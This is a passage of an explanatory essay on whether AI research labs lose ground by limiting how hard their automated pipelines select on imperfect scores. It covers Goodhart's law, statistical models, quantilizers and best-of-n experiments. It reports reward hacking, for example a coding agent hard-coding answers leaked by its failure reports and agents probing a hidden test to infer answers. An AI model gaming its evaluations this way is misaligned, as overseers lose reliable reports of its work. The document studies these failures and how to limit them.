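# The competitive cost of limiting optimization in automated research

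## What is being limited, and what it means to lose ground

In automated research, AI systems propose ideas, test them and decide which to keep, with little human involvement at each step. Most of these systems improve by selection. They make many attempts, score each one on something a computer can measure, and build on whatever scored best. The score never exactly matches what the researchers want, so a system that makes enough attempts will eventually find some that score well only because of that mismatch. A laboratory can guard against this by limiting how hard its system selects, for instance by testing fewer attempts, but it may then fall behind rivals that don't do the same.

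### How a research pipeline works

A research pipeline is a system that repeatedly generates candidate research outputs, scores them and selects some to keep or build on. A candidate may be an idea, a program, a trained model, a proof or a paper. One of the simplest pipelines is autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that has given its name to the pattern. An AI agent starts with a script that trains a small language model. It edits the script, perhaps changing the model's architecture or the batch size, and trains a new model for five minutes. It then measures the new model's error on validation data, which is text held back from training. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and works from there. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries another. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight, according to the blog post *karpathy/autoresearch*.

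This pipeline selects candidates by validation error, which is its proxy score, a measurable stand-in for what the laboratory wants. A candidate's true value is its worth by the standard the laboratory cares about. Here that standard might be whether a training recipe still helps when someone trains a far larger model for weeks, which a five-minute run cannot settle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits the success of the loop to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous". The signal is unambiguous about whether the error fell, but laboratories usually find out late or never whether the fall was worth having. Proxy accuracy, written ρ, is the correlation between proxy score and true value across candidates. At ρ = 1 the highest scorer is always the best candidate, and at ρ = 0 the score carries no information about value, at least if the relationship between the two is linear.

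Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, describes every pipeline of this sort as a single optimization problem. Write τ for one complete run of the system, e(τ) for its proxy score, κ(τ) for its cost and B for the budget. The pipeline then tries to

maximize e(τ) over all runs τ with κ(τ) ≤ B.

That line doesn't include true value, so a better score can come either from a search that found something good or from a scoring procedure that overrates what the search found. Akhbari points out that one cannot tell which from a leaderboard.

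### Why the top score misleads

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The more familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, came later: *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. Two of them need nothing more than selection on an imperfect score, and those two carry most of what follows. (The others arise when someone's intervention changes how the measure is produced, or when another party with its own goals games it.)

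One of the two is noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus luck. In the overnight run, luck might be a favourable random seed or a validation set that happens to suit a particular edit. The top scorer is then likely to be both good and lucky. If luck and true value are both normally distributed and vary equally among the candidates, on average half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because under these assumptions the winner still has the highest expected true value, and testing more candidates still raises the expected true value of the one selected. A laboratory that faces only this kind of noise loses value by limiting its search, and gains little except a smaller gap between the winner's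 score and its true value.

Exploits are the more serious mechanism. An exploit is a candidate that scores high because of a flaw in the proxy and has little or no true value. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes into a region where the old relation between score and value no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, attributes the danger to "optimizing too hard", since typical outputs stay where the proxy works. A flaw matters only if it favours the wrong candidates. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scorer that adds the same constant to every candidate is miscalibrated but harmless, because the ranking does not change.

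The number of candidates matters because exploits can be rare. Suppose an exploit turns up once in 200 independent attempts and outscores every honest candidate. A pipeline that tests 20 candidates has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, one that tests 100 has a 39 percent chance, and one that tests 1,000 is almost certain to find it and therefore to select it. Taken far enough, this leads to overoptimization, in which the proxy score still rises while true value falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the severity depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which describes how large the rare errors are. Over-optimizing is useless for the true goal in the paper's weak form of the law and harmful to it in the strong form, which long tails make more likely.

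*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were asked to write a program that recognizes which Quranic verses a person has recited from a garbled transcript. Each agent had the same instructions and could run up to 30 experiments in an hour, keeping only changes that lowered an error score. Over three runs each, Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with a mean error of 0.078, while Codex ran between 16 and 30 and reached 0.007, apparently a tenfold advantage. Codex was only modestly ahead at the thirteenth experiment, and much of the lead it gained after that came from memorizing answers, which the instructions did not forbid. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one mapped a single garbled transcript directly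 to the right verse.

Akhbari calls what is lost by selecting under a miscalibrated proxy the "overfitting tax": the more runs the search ranks, the more likely it is that the top run's proxy score is too high. Splitting the search into many small rounds does not necessarily help, because the risk depends on the total number of runs scored. The tax is also hard to avoid by searching less, because search produces the good results too. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems in *AI Finds A Way*, including exploits and real discoveries, such as the unorthodox move with which the program AlphaGo startled Go professionals in 2016. They attribute both to the same optimization process. Any limit strong enough to suppress the exploits will probably suppress some of the discoveries.

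### Three limits

A candidate cap is a fixed limit on how many candidates the pipeline scores before choosing one. In the overnight example, the agent might stop after 20 edits instead of 100. Similar caps are already common, to control expense. Among the systems Akhbari surveys, the basic form of Glia, which designs scheduling software for computer clusters, stops at 15 simulation runs, and EvoX, which evolves programs, stops at 100 evaluations per task.

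With randomized selection, the pipeline considers as many candidates as before but picks at random among those that pass a threshold, instead of taking the top scorer. Suppose the agent tries its 100 edits as one batch and picks one of the ten best at random. An exploit that ranks first is then chosen one time in ten instead of every time. However, a legitimate edit that ranks first is also chosen only one time in ten, and if all ten are exploits, random selection offers no protection.

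AIRA2, a system from Meta that trains models for data-science competitions, uses a milder lottery to decide which earlier candidates to build on (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, *AIRA2*, 2026). It chooses the candidate ranked r among N with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)^(1/T), where T controls how random the choice is. With ten candidates and T = 0.2, the value Akhbari reports, it chooses the top-ranked candidate about 45 percent of the time. The lottery is meant to add variety to the search and is not used for the final choice.

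A feedback limit restricts how much the pipeline learns from each evaluation. The agent in the example might hear only whether an edit beat the best so far, not by how much. Withholding the number helps because every score reveals something about the test. Akhbari describes agents in Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researcher that submitted both possible answers to a hidden question and compared the scores to work out which was right. The leak was more direct in the Quran experiment, where the failure report printed the correct verse numbers and Codex copied them in.

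Automated research systems differ a good deal in how much evaluation information they let the search use. Agents in AIRA2 see a score but never the answers behind it, and the system makes its final choice on data not used in the search. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a loop that uses one evaluation set to diagnose errors, pick the winner and decide when to stop, and warns that this reuse risks overfitting to the set.

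A laboratory can adopt any of these limits without using less computing power. Randomized selection and feedback limits need not reduce the number of experiments, and a laboratory that caps its candidates can use the freed computing time to score them better. For example, testing 100 candidates once each at five minutes per run takes 500 minutes, as does testing 20 candidates five times each with different random seeds. Averaging each candidate's five scores cuts the variance due to the seeds to a fifth. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help against an exploit that scores well every time, which requires a different kind of check, such as fresh test data or a person reading the code.

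A laboratory that wants to run fewer experiments could also have its agents think harder before running any. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) had agents propose several ideas, compare them, and train only the most promising. Across 4,000 training runs in three research loops, this produced better final results than the ordinary loop did with the same number of runs. The result is encouraging, but the agent's judgment is another proxy, and Ji and Ding found that it became substantially less reliable late in the loop.

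### What a laboratory can lose

The comparison here is between two laboratories with the same models, computing budget and proxy. The capped laboratory limits its selection by one of these means, and the uncapped laboratory does not. The capped laboratory loses ground to the extent that the limit weakens its position against the uncapped one.

A system can be worse placed than its rivals in performance, cost or date, which Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals do, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. He writes that most contests involve all three, but how much each one counts matters. In a pure race to be first, a system twice as good at half the price still loses if it comes 100 days late.

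A candidate cap mostly threatens performance, because the best of 20 honest candidates will usually be worse than the best of 100. It may even help on cost and date, since 20 runs finish sooner than 100, unless the laboratory uses the saved time for slow checks such as human review. Kokotajlo argues that when competitors give up things people value for a small edge, that edge decides the outcome only where competition is extremely intense. The same reasoning applies to a capped laboratory with a slight disadvantage.

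A second distinction is between what the laboratory has and what others believe it has. Forgone value is the expected true value that a laboratory gives up by limiting selection. Forgone standing is the rank, publicity or funding it gives up when outsiders judge the rivals by the proxy score. For example, if the uncapped laboratory wins a leaderboard with an exploit, the capped laboratory has forgone standing but no value. It may still lose value later, because investors and recruits respond to leaderboards, and research depends on money and staff.

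The Quran experiment gives a rough idea of how different the two can look. On the visible score, the agent that stopped early lost by a factor of ten. Askarbekuly and colleagues then ran a second study in which they scored the finished programs on held-out recordings, removed the answers from the failure reports, told both agents about the hidden test and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized answers and the tenfold gap both disappeared. Codex again ran more experiments on average and did somewhat better on the main part of the hidden test, with a mean error of 0.085 against 0.121. However, one of its three programs made a large error on a recording that was not a recitation. The extra search may therefore have improved true value somewhat as well, but it is impossible to be sure because the agents ran on different underlying models and each had only three runs.

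What matters for the capped laboratory is how much value and standing it gives up, how that loss changes with the accuracy of the proxy, and whether it can bear the loss alone while its rivals continue as before. No known study measures the loss directly by comparing a laboratory that limits its selection with an otherwise equal rival that does not. The Quran experiment compares two agents on one task, but it did not impose a limit on only one of them. Estimates therefore have to come from statistical theory, controlled experiments on models and research agents, reports from laboratories and leaderboards, older fields that also pick winners by imperfect scores, and the theory and record of companies deciding whether to hold back.

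## Statistical theory: how much value a limit gives up

Statistical theory can calculate how much value is lost by limiting selection, but only given an assumption about the proxy's errors. The most convenient assumption is that proxy score and true value follow a joint normal distribution. In that case, limiting selection loses little value when the score is noisy and a lot when it is accurate. Real proxies also have exploits, occasional huge errors and persistent biases, some of which reverse this result.

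### The cost under normal errors

Measure each candidate's true value V from the average candidate, so that the average is zero, and write σ for the standard deviation of true value across candidates. If the candidates are training recipes, σ might be a saving of one percent in training cost. Rescale the proxy score S so that it has mean zero and standard deviation one. If S and V are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the true value of any candidate splits into two parts:

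V = ρσS + e

Here e is a normal error with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ²), independent of S. The pipeline sees only S, so picking the top scorer does nothing to e, which averages zero for the winner as it does for every other candidate. The expected true value of the winner among n candidates is therefore

E[V] = ρ · σ · m(n),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

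m(n) has no simple exact formula, but (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4 is a very close approximation (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*). To two decimals, the true values are 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. m(n) grows slowly, and its growth keeps slowing as n increases. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million adds about 1.6, slightly less than going from 10 to 1,000.

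A laboratory that scores only 10 candidates while its rival scores 1,000 gives up (3.24 − 1.54)ρσ, or 1.70ρσ, in value. That is 0.34σ with a poor proxy (ρ = 0.2) and 1.53σ with a good one (ρ = 0.9). In the recipe example, the capped laboratory's choice saves about a third of a percent less with the poor proxy and about one and a half percent less with the good one.

The capped laboratory forgoes about 53 percent of its rival's gain from selection whatever the score's accuracy, ρ, because ρ multiplies both laboratories' gains equally. When the score is noisy, the absolute loss is small only because selection achieves little for either laboratory. Milder caps give up much less of the gain: 23 percent for stopping at 100 instead of 1,000, and 6 percent for stopping at 500.

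Candidates in a real pipeline are rarely independent, because an agent's edits share most of their code. If every pair of candidates has correlation r in both score and value, the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, the cap gives up half as much value in absolute terms, but still 53 percent of the gain. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the expected maximum of n standard normal variables is at most √(2 ln n), whether or not they are independent. For 1,000 candidates, the bound is 3.72. It assumes that every candidate comes from the same normal distribution, but an agent that learns from its scores will produce different candidates late in the run than early on.

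Randomized selection gives up a similar amount of value. The post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for the expected value of a normal draw at any rank, and averaging over the ten highest ranks among 100 gives 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. A laboratory that scores 100 candidates and picks one of the top ten at random therefore keeps, on average, 69 percent of the gain it would have had from the top scorer. It would do about as well by scoring only 15 candidates and taking the best.

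### The odds of beating a rival

Averages don't show how often the capped laboratory gets the better result. Each winner's true value varies around its mean because of variation in the top score and the error term e, which accounts for most of the variation when the proxy is poor. If s(n) is the standard deviation of the top score, the variance of the winner's true value is σ²(ρ²s(n)² + 1 − ρ²). Balakrishnan and colleagues' formula for s(n) gives 0.59 for 10 candidates and 0.35 for 1,000.

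At ρ = 0.2, the uncapped laboratory leads by 0.34σ on average, with a standard deviation of 1.39σ. If the lead is normally distributed, the capped laboratory has the better result about 40 percent of the time. At ρ = 0.9, the average lead rises to 1.53σ and its standard deviation falls to 0.87σ, so the capped laboratory has the better result only about 4 percent of the time.

The capped laboratory's odds are far worse if outsiders judge the two laboratories by proxy score. Together they have drawn 1,010 candidates from the same source, 10 of them by the capped laboratory, and each candidate is equally likely to have the top score. The capped laboratory therefore has a 10 in 1,010 chance of winning, or about 1 percent, however accurate the proxy is. This holds for any distribution of scores without ties. Against nine uncapped rivals, its chance falls to about one in 900. At ρ = 0.2, the capped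 laboratory therefore loses little value in a single contest but almost always ranks below its uncapped rival on proxy score.

Even the uncapped laboratory does less well than its scores suggest in contests that reward only an exceptional result. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* examines how often the candidate with the highest score is also the best of the batch. For any correlation below one between score and true quality, that probability falls towards 1/n as the batch grows, although a higher correlation raises it for a given n. The top-scoring candidate in a large search is therefore usually good but unlikely to be the best candidate found.

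Research also rarely consists of one contest. In the overnight loop described earlier, each round starts from the last winner, so a shortfall carries forward. If the two laboratories complete the same number of rounds, gains add up, and each round offers fresh candidates with the same spread, then the average gap grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random part of the difference grows only with the square root of that number. At ρ = 0.2, the capped laboratory has a 40 percent chance of being ahead after one round, 22 percent after ten and 4 percent after 52. After a year of weekly rounds with this poor proxy, it is as likely to be ahead as after one round with a good proxy, and it is almost 18σ behind on average.

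However, small rounds might be quicker. Since 3.24 is 2.1 times 1.54, the capped laboratory keeps pace if it completes 2.1 rounds of ten for every round of 1,000 that its rival completes. That requires only 21 evaluations against 1,000, which suggests that a cap per round could slow progress very little. The calculation overstates the case for small rounds, because it assumes that each improvement still helps after later ones are made and that equally promising edits never run out. It also doesn't account for exploits.

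### Rare exploits

The earlier example of an exploit that turns up once in 200 attempts and outscores every honest candidate is easy to add to the model. Let an exploit be worth no more than the average candidate, so its true value is zero. A search of n candidates avoids exploits altogether with probability 0.995^n, and if it meets even one, the pipeline selects it. The expected true value of the winner becomes

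E[V] = 0.995^n · ρ · σ · m(n),

where ρ now describes the honest candidates only.

| Candidates scored | m(n) | Expected value at ρ = 0.2, no exploits | Expected value at ρ = 0.9, no exploits | Expected value at ρ = 0.9, 0.5% exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31σ | 1.38σ | 1.32σ |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.43σ | 1.94σ | 1.59σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50σ | 2.26σ | 1.37σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65σ | 2.92σ | 0.02σ |

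A flaw that affects only one candidate in 200 is enough to cause overoptimization. Such exploits hardly affect a search of ten candidates, but they ruin a search of 1,000, which has less than a 1 percent chance of avoiding them. Expected value peaks at 1.59σ with about 38 candidates, then declines even though the winner's proxy score keeps rising.

The laboratory doesn't need to find the exact peak, since any cap from 25 to 60 candidates comes within 3 percent of the best result. A cap of ten is too strict, and a laboratory using it beats an uncapped rival only if the rival scores more than about 110 candidates.

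A more accurate proxy now increases the capped laboratory's advantage, the reverse of the earlier result. Against a rival that scores 1,000 candidates, a laboratory capped at ten leads by 1.30σ at ρ = 0.9 and by 0.29σ at ρ = 0.2. The more accurate the proxy is on honest candidates, the more the uncapped laboratory loses by selecting an exploit instead. The best cap is the same at every accuracy, because ρσ only multiplies the expression.

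That last result changes if exploits do damage. Suppose each exploit has a true value of −σ, as when a flawed training recipe wastes a large run. The best cap then falls to 27 candidates at ρ = 0.9 and to 14 at ρ = 0.2. The second cap is lower because further search with a poor proxy adds too little value to justify the extra risk.

Randomized selection does very well in this model. About five of 1,000 candidates are exploits, so a laboratory that picks at random from the top 50 has about a 10 percent chance of choosing one. At ρ = 0.9, its expected value is about 1.70σ, which is more than any cap can achieve. Picking from the top 100 gives about 1.52σ. However, the laboratory has to run all 1,000 evaluations, and exploits must be scarce. If they made up 5 percent of candidates instead of 0.5 percent, they would fill the top 50, and random selection from that group would yield almost no value.

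*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a more general result that rests on the same condition. It analyses an agent that moves among states, some of which report a false reward. The agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those whose reported reward exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, where the agent can stay in any state, its average shortfall from the best possible reward approaches zero as the fraction of corrupt states becomes small. The method is useful when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

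### Heavy-tailed errors

In that model, an exploit either occurs or doesn't, but many proxies have errors of all sizes, including a few enormous ones. The important part of the error distribution is then its tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two heavy-tailed variables is very large, usually one of them is huge, whereas two normal variables of equal variance would typically both be moderately large.

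Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this does to selection. Let the proxy score be V + X, where V is true value and X is an error independent of it, and keep only candidates that score above a threshold t. They note that this could model an agent that takes random acceptable actions, which is randomized selection. Their two theorems describe what happens as t rises without limit:

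- If the error is heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, a slightly stronger condition) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates. Selection then achieves nothing.
- If the error has a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal error does, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected candidates grows without limit.

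Under heavy-tailed error, the uncapped laboratory's extra search eventually stops helping and then undoes the earlier gains, until the candidate it selects is no better than one picked at random. A laboratory with a suitable cap gives up no value against such a rival, and neither does one that sets a lower threshold and chooses at random among the candidates above it. However, the theorems describe what happens as the number of candidates grows without bound, and do not establish how many a laboratory would have to score before extra search starts to hurt. If the tails are only slightly heavy, that number could be larger than any laboratory would ever reach.

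Light-tailed error is not enough for the favourable theorem, which also requires the error to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value is standard normal. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average receive a normal error with variance 4, and all others receive no error. The score is unbiased at every level of true value, and the errors are light-tailed. But extreme scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because a large error there is far more common than an equally large true value. Kwa and colleagues put the limiting true value at zero. Direct calculation puts it at one standard deviation above the average, because candidates at the top of the middle group need the smallest errors to reach an extreme score. On either figure, selecting harder eventually stops raising the true value of the winner.

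Whether actual proxies have heavy tails has to be measured, and the available measurements come from a neighbouring field. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which are networks trained to score chatbot responses. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha looked approximately normal across 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat, which suggests light-tailed errors. Yet experiments with reward models do find overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to dependence between error and true value.

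Automated research uses many kinds of scores, and some probably behave worse. A program that skips its computation can register an almost unlimited speedup, while an accuracy score cannot exceed 100 percent. A bounded score rules out the catastrophic result in the theorem, but an exploit that reaches the ceiling can still win. If a laboratory clips all scores at some ceiling and breaks ties at random, it has in effect adopted randomized selection. Clipping gives up value when true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which clipping would make insensitive to huge gains and losses.

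Every limit gives up more value when true value is heavy-tailed. Suppose the score is perfectly accurate and true value follows a Pareto distribution in which doubling the value makes a candidate eight times rarer. A laboratory that scores 10 candidates instead of 1,000 then forgoes about 88 percent of the gain from selection, compared with 53 percent under the normal model. If most of the value of research comes from a few breakthroughs, the normal model therefore understates the loss from a limit, provided that the proxy scores breakthroughs highly.

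### Fewer candidates, scored better

So far the capped laboratory has not used the computing time it saves, which could go into repeated scoring. If the error is independent from one scoring to the next, averaging k scores raises the accuracy from ρ to

ρ_k = √( kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²) ).

At ρ = 0.3, scoring each candidate ten times raises the accuracy to 0.71. A laboratory capped at 100 candidates that scores each one ten times can then expect its best candidate to have a true value of 1.77σ. An uncapped laboratory that uses the same 1,000 evaluations to score 1,000 candidates once each can expect 0.97σ, so the capped laboratory does 82 percent better. Even a cap of ten candidates gives a better result than scoring 1,000 once, since ten candidates scored 100 times each yield 1.47σ. The best division of 1,000 evaluations is about 50 candidates scored 20 times each, which yields 1.83σ. Drug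 developers face much the same choice between screening more compounds and testing fewer of them well.

This works because accuracy enters the formula directly, whereas the number of candidates enters through m(n), which grows slowly. The advantage disappears as the proxy improves, because there is less noise to remove. Scoring a tenth as many candidates ten times each is better than scoring all of them once if ρ is below about 0.74, and worse above that. At ρ = 0.9, the laboratory would get 2.48σ instead of 2.92σ.

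Rescoring does not reduce an error that repeats, such as a validation set's consistent bias towards one kind of recipe. If all the error repeats, accuracy stays at 0.3 and the laboratory with 100 candidates gets 0.75σ, less than its rival's 0.97σ. If half the variance of the error repeats and half changes with each scoring, the two laboratories get almost the same result, at 0.98σ and 0.97σ. A laboratory therefore needs to know how much of its error repeats before it can tell whether a cap is worthwhile. It can find out by scoring a few candidates several times and comparing the averages with a better measure.

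For errors that repeat, the remedy is to change the score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate how unfamiliar each candidate is to the scorer and subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity before picking the top one. They developed the method for language models that generate many answers and submit the best-scoring one, where accuracy often rises and then falls as the number of answers grows. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that the method's expected advantage over plain top-score selection grows at least in proportion to √(log N), where N is the number of candidates. Because m(n) grows at the same rate for large n, the benefit of correcting the score in their setting grows at least as fast as the benefit of further search. In research, however, the penalty would also count against many of the most valuable candidates, which are often unfamiliar too.

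### The quantilizer guarantee

All these calculations require some knowledge of the proxy's errors. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what a limit can guarantee when almost nothing is known about them. Her proposed quantilizer, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. It weights each action by its probability under a base distribution that people consider reasonably safe. In a research pipeline, the base distribution is whatever the system generates before selection, and choosing at random among the top 10 of 100 candidates approximates a 0.1-quantilizer.

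The guarantee follows in two steps. Write D(a) for the probability of candidate a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q can multiply the probability of what remains by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be any hidden cost that the proxy overlooks. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all candidates gives

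E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of a random draw from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows which candidates have hidden costs. If exploits make up 0.5 percent of the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer selects one at most 5 percent of the time, however high the exploits score.

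Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal in a worst-case sense. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem for a setting in which the hidden cost averages at most k under the base distribution and an opponent chooses which candidates carry it. If a strategy makes some candidate 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the opponent does the most damage by putting all the cost on that candidate, and the strategy's expected loss is k/q. Among all strategies that keep this ratio to 1/q or less, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score, and therefore the best guaranteed total of score minus hidden cost under that limit.

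Taking the best of ten candidates makes no candidate more than ten times as likely as before, so a cap of ten candidates has the same worst-case guarantee against hidden harm as a 0.1-quantilizer. Under the normal model, the best of ten has an expected score of 1.54, while a random pick from the top 10 of 100 has an expected score of 1.73. The random pick scores about 12 percent higher but requires ten times as many evaluations. A laboratory should prefer it if scoring takes few resources, and the cap otherwise.

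A quantilizer limits the ratio for every candidate, but developers of language models more often penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained system's outputs depart from the base distribution on average. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed error, a system can keep this average departure arbitrarily small and still attain an arbitrarily high proxy score with no gain in true value. It does so by producing, on rare occasions, outputs with enormous errors. A quantilizer cannot do this because it can make those outputs at most 1/q times as likely as they are under the base distribution.

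Quantilizers reduce performance even if the proxy has no exploits. Under the normal model, the loss is the 31 percent calculated above for the top 10 of 100. MIRI acknowledges that agents of this kind are less likely to find extraordinary strategies, which reduces the benefits of powerful AI systems along with the risks. A worst-case guarantee is worth this loss if the worst case is plausible and serious, but it could easily not be worth it for a laboratory whose exploits only waste some time.

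Carey formalizes a version of this point. A quantilizer has the best guarantee when a candidate's true worth can fall far below its score but exceed it only by a limited amount. If losses are limited and hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either taking the top scorer or not selecting at all. Research seems to include both situations. A mistaken proof that someone will check before using wastes at most the effort of checking, while a flawed safety test for a deployed system could cause great harm.

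Carey also tried the method on three computer games with deliberately misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score for leaning. Systems that maximized the score exploited the flaw in all three games. Quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations avoided the worst exploits and did better on the real objective. But they beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations by a substantial margin only in the hopping game, and only when they used the top 1 percent. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation.

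Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and they would struggle in a pipeline that builds on its own winners because the increases in probability multiply across rounds. If each round can make a choice ten times as likely, three rounds can make a particular sequence of choices 1,000 times as likely, the same increase that a single uncapped search of 1,000 candidates can produce. The guarantee also assumes that the base distribution contains few exploits. In the Quran experiment, every one of Codex's final programs contained memorized answers, so choosing among them at random would not have helped.

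### When a limit is cheap

To apply these results, a laboratory has to estimate ρ, and its existing data will probably be misleading. Laboratories mostly follow up high-scoring candidates, and the correlation is lower within that group. Under the normal model, a ρ of 0.9 across all candidates falls to about 0.65 among the top-scoring tenth. A laboratory that looked only at past winners would therefore overestimate the proxy's noise and underestimate how much value a cap gives up. A small random pilot can lead to the opposite error, because it is likely to miss rare exploits. If 0.5 percent of candidates are exploits, a sample of 50 will contain none 78 percent of the time. The proxy then looks excellent and a cap appears to give up a lot of value, even though a search of 1,000 candidates would almost certainly end in an exploit.

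A limit gives up little value when the score is noisy and a lot when it is accurate, but this rule holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Scores and values must stay roughly normal all the way to the top of the range, exploits must be too rare for the planned search to find one, and the comparison must be of true value over a small number of rounds. If outsiders judge by the proxy score, a noisy proxy doesn't protect the capped laboratory, and over many rounds even a small loss grows large. A limit can produce a net gain under a noisy proxy if most of the noise is redrawn at each scoring and the laboratory uses its savings to rescore candidates. The gain can be larger still when the proxy is accurate but has a few exploits, because the uncapped rival then has the most value to lose.

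## Experiments on choosing among model outputs

Selection strength is easiest to study in a language model that answers short questions. In the best-of-n procedure, an experimenter draws n answers to one question, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The experimenter then repeats this with a different n. Best-of-n is in effect a one-round research pipeline, with n as its candidate cap. Answers take seconds to generate, so n can run into the thousands.

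### A second score for true value

To measure how selection affects true value, experimenters need a second score, called the gold score, that plays no part in the selection. For a mathematics problem, this can come from an answer key. Summaries and advice have no answer key, so experimenters often use a large reward model, the gold model, as a stand-in for true value and train smaller reward models to imitate it. Reward models ordinarily learn from people who compare pairs of answers, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains. Training adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ of two answers so that 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)) matches the probability that someone prefers the first. When the smaller models are trained, the gold model makes these comparisons instead of people.

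Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in 2022 to measure curves that most later work builds on. As the number of answers, n, grew, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. They plotted the score against the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's ordinary output, which for best-of-n is at most ln n − 1 + 1/n. This bound grows slowly, from 1.4 for ten answers to 5.9 for 1,000, so a fall that looks gradual on their plot can take thousands of answers to appear.

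Later experiments have found the same rise and fall with newer reward models, including two small ones from 2025 that Yu and colleagues tested on school mathematics. Other curve shapes have also appeared in later experiments, several of which use answer keys or software tests instead of a gold model. A gold model is itself a proxy, and a bad answer counts as good if both the reward model and the gold model score it highly. Experiments that use a gold model therefore probably understate how often selection finds exploits.

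### Four shapes, and a fifth

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out what the true-value curve can look like. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u, which runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 1 for the highest. If r(u) is the average true value of answers at percentile u, the best of n answers has an expected true value of

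f(n) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1, so the outcome depends increasingly on the value of the highest-scoring answers. Khalaf and colleagues classify the curves by the slope of r(u) at u = 0 and u = 1.

| True value as n grows | r(u) among the lowest scores | r(u) among the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Rising | Rising |
| Rises, then falls (overoptimization) | Rising | Falling |
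| Falls, then rises | Falling | Rising |
| Falls throughout | Falling | Falling |

Their illustration of overoptimization has r(u) proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. The integral is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). The average value is 0.19 for a random answer, peaks at 0.68 for the best of 12, and falls to 0.27 for the best of 100 and 0.03 for the best of 1,000. The peak is fairly broad, as in the exploit model of the previous section, and any cap from 6 to 25 keeps at least 87 percent of the peak value.

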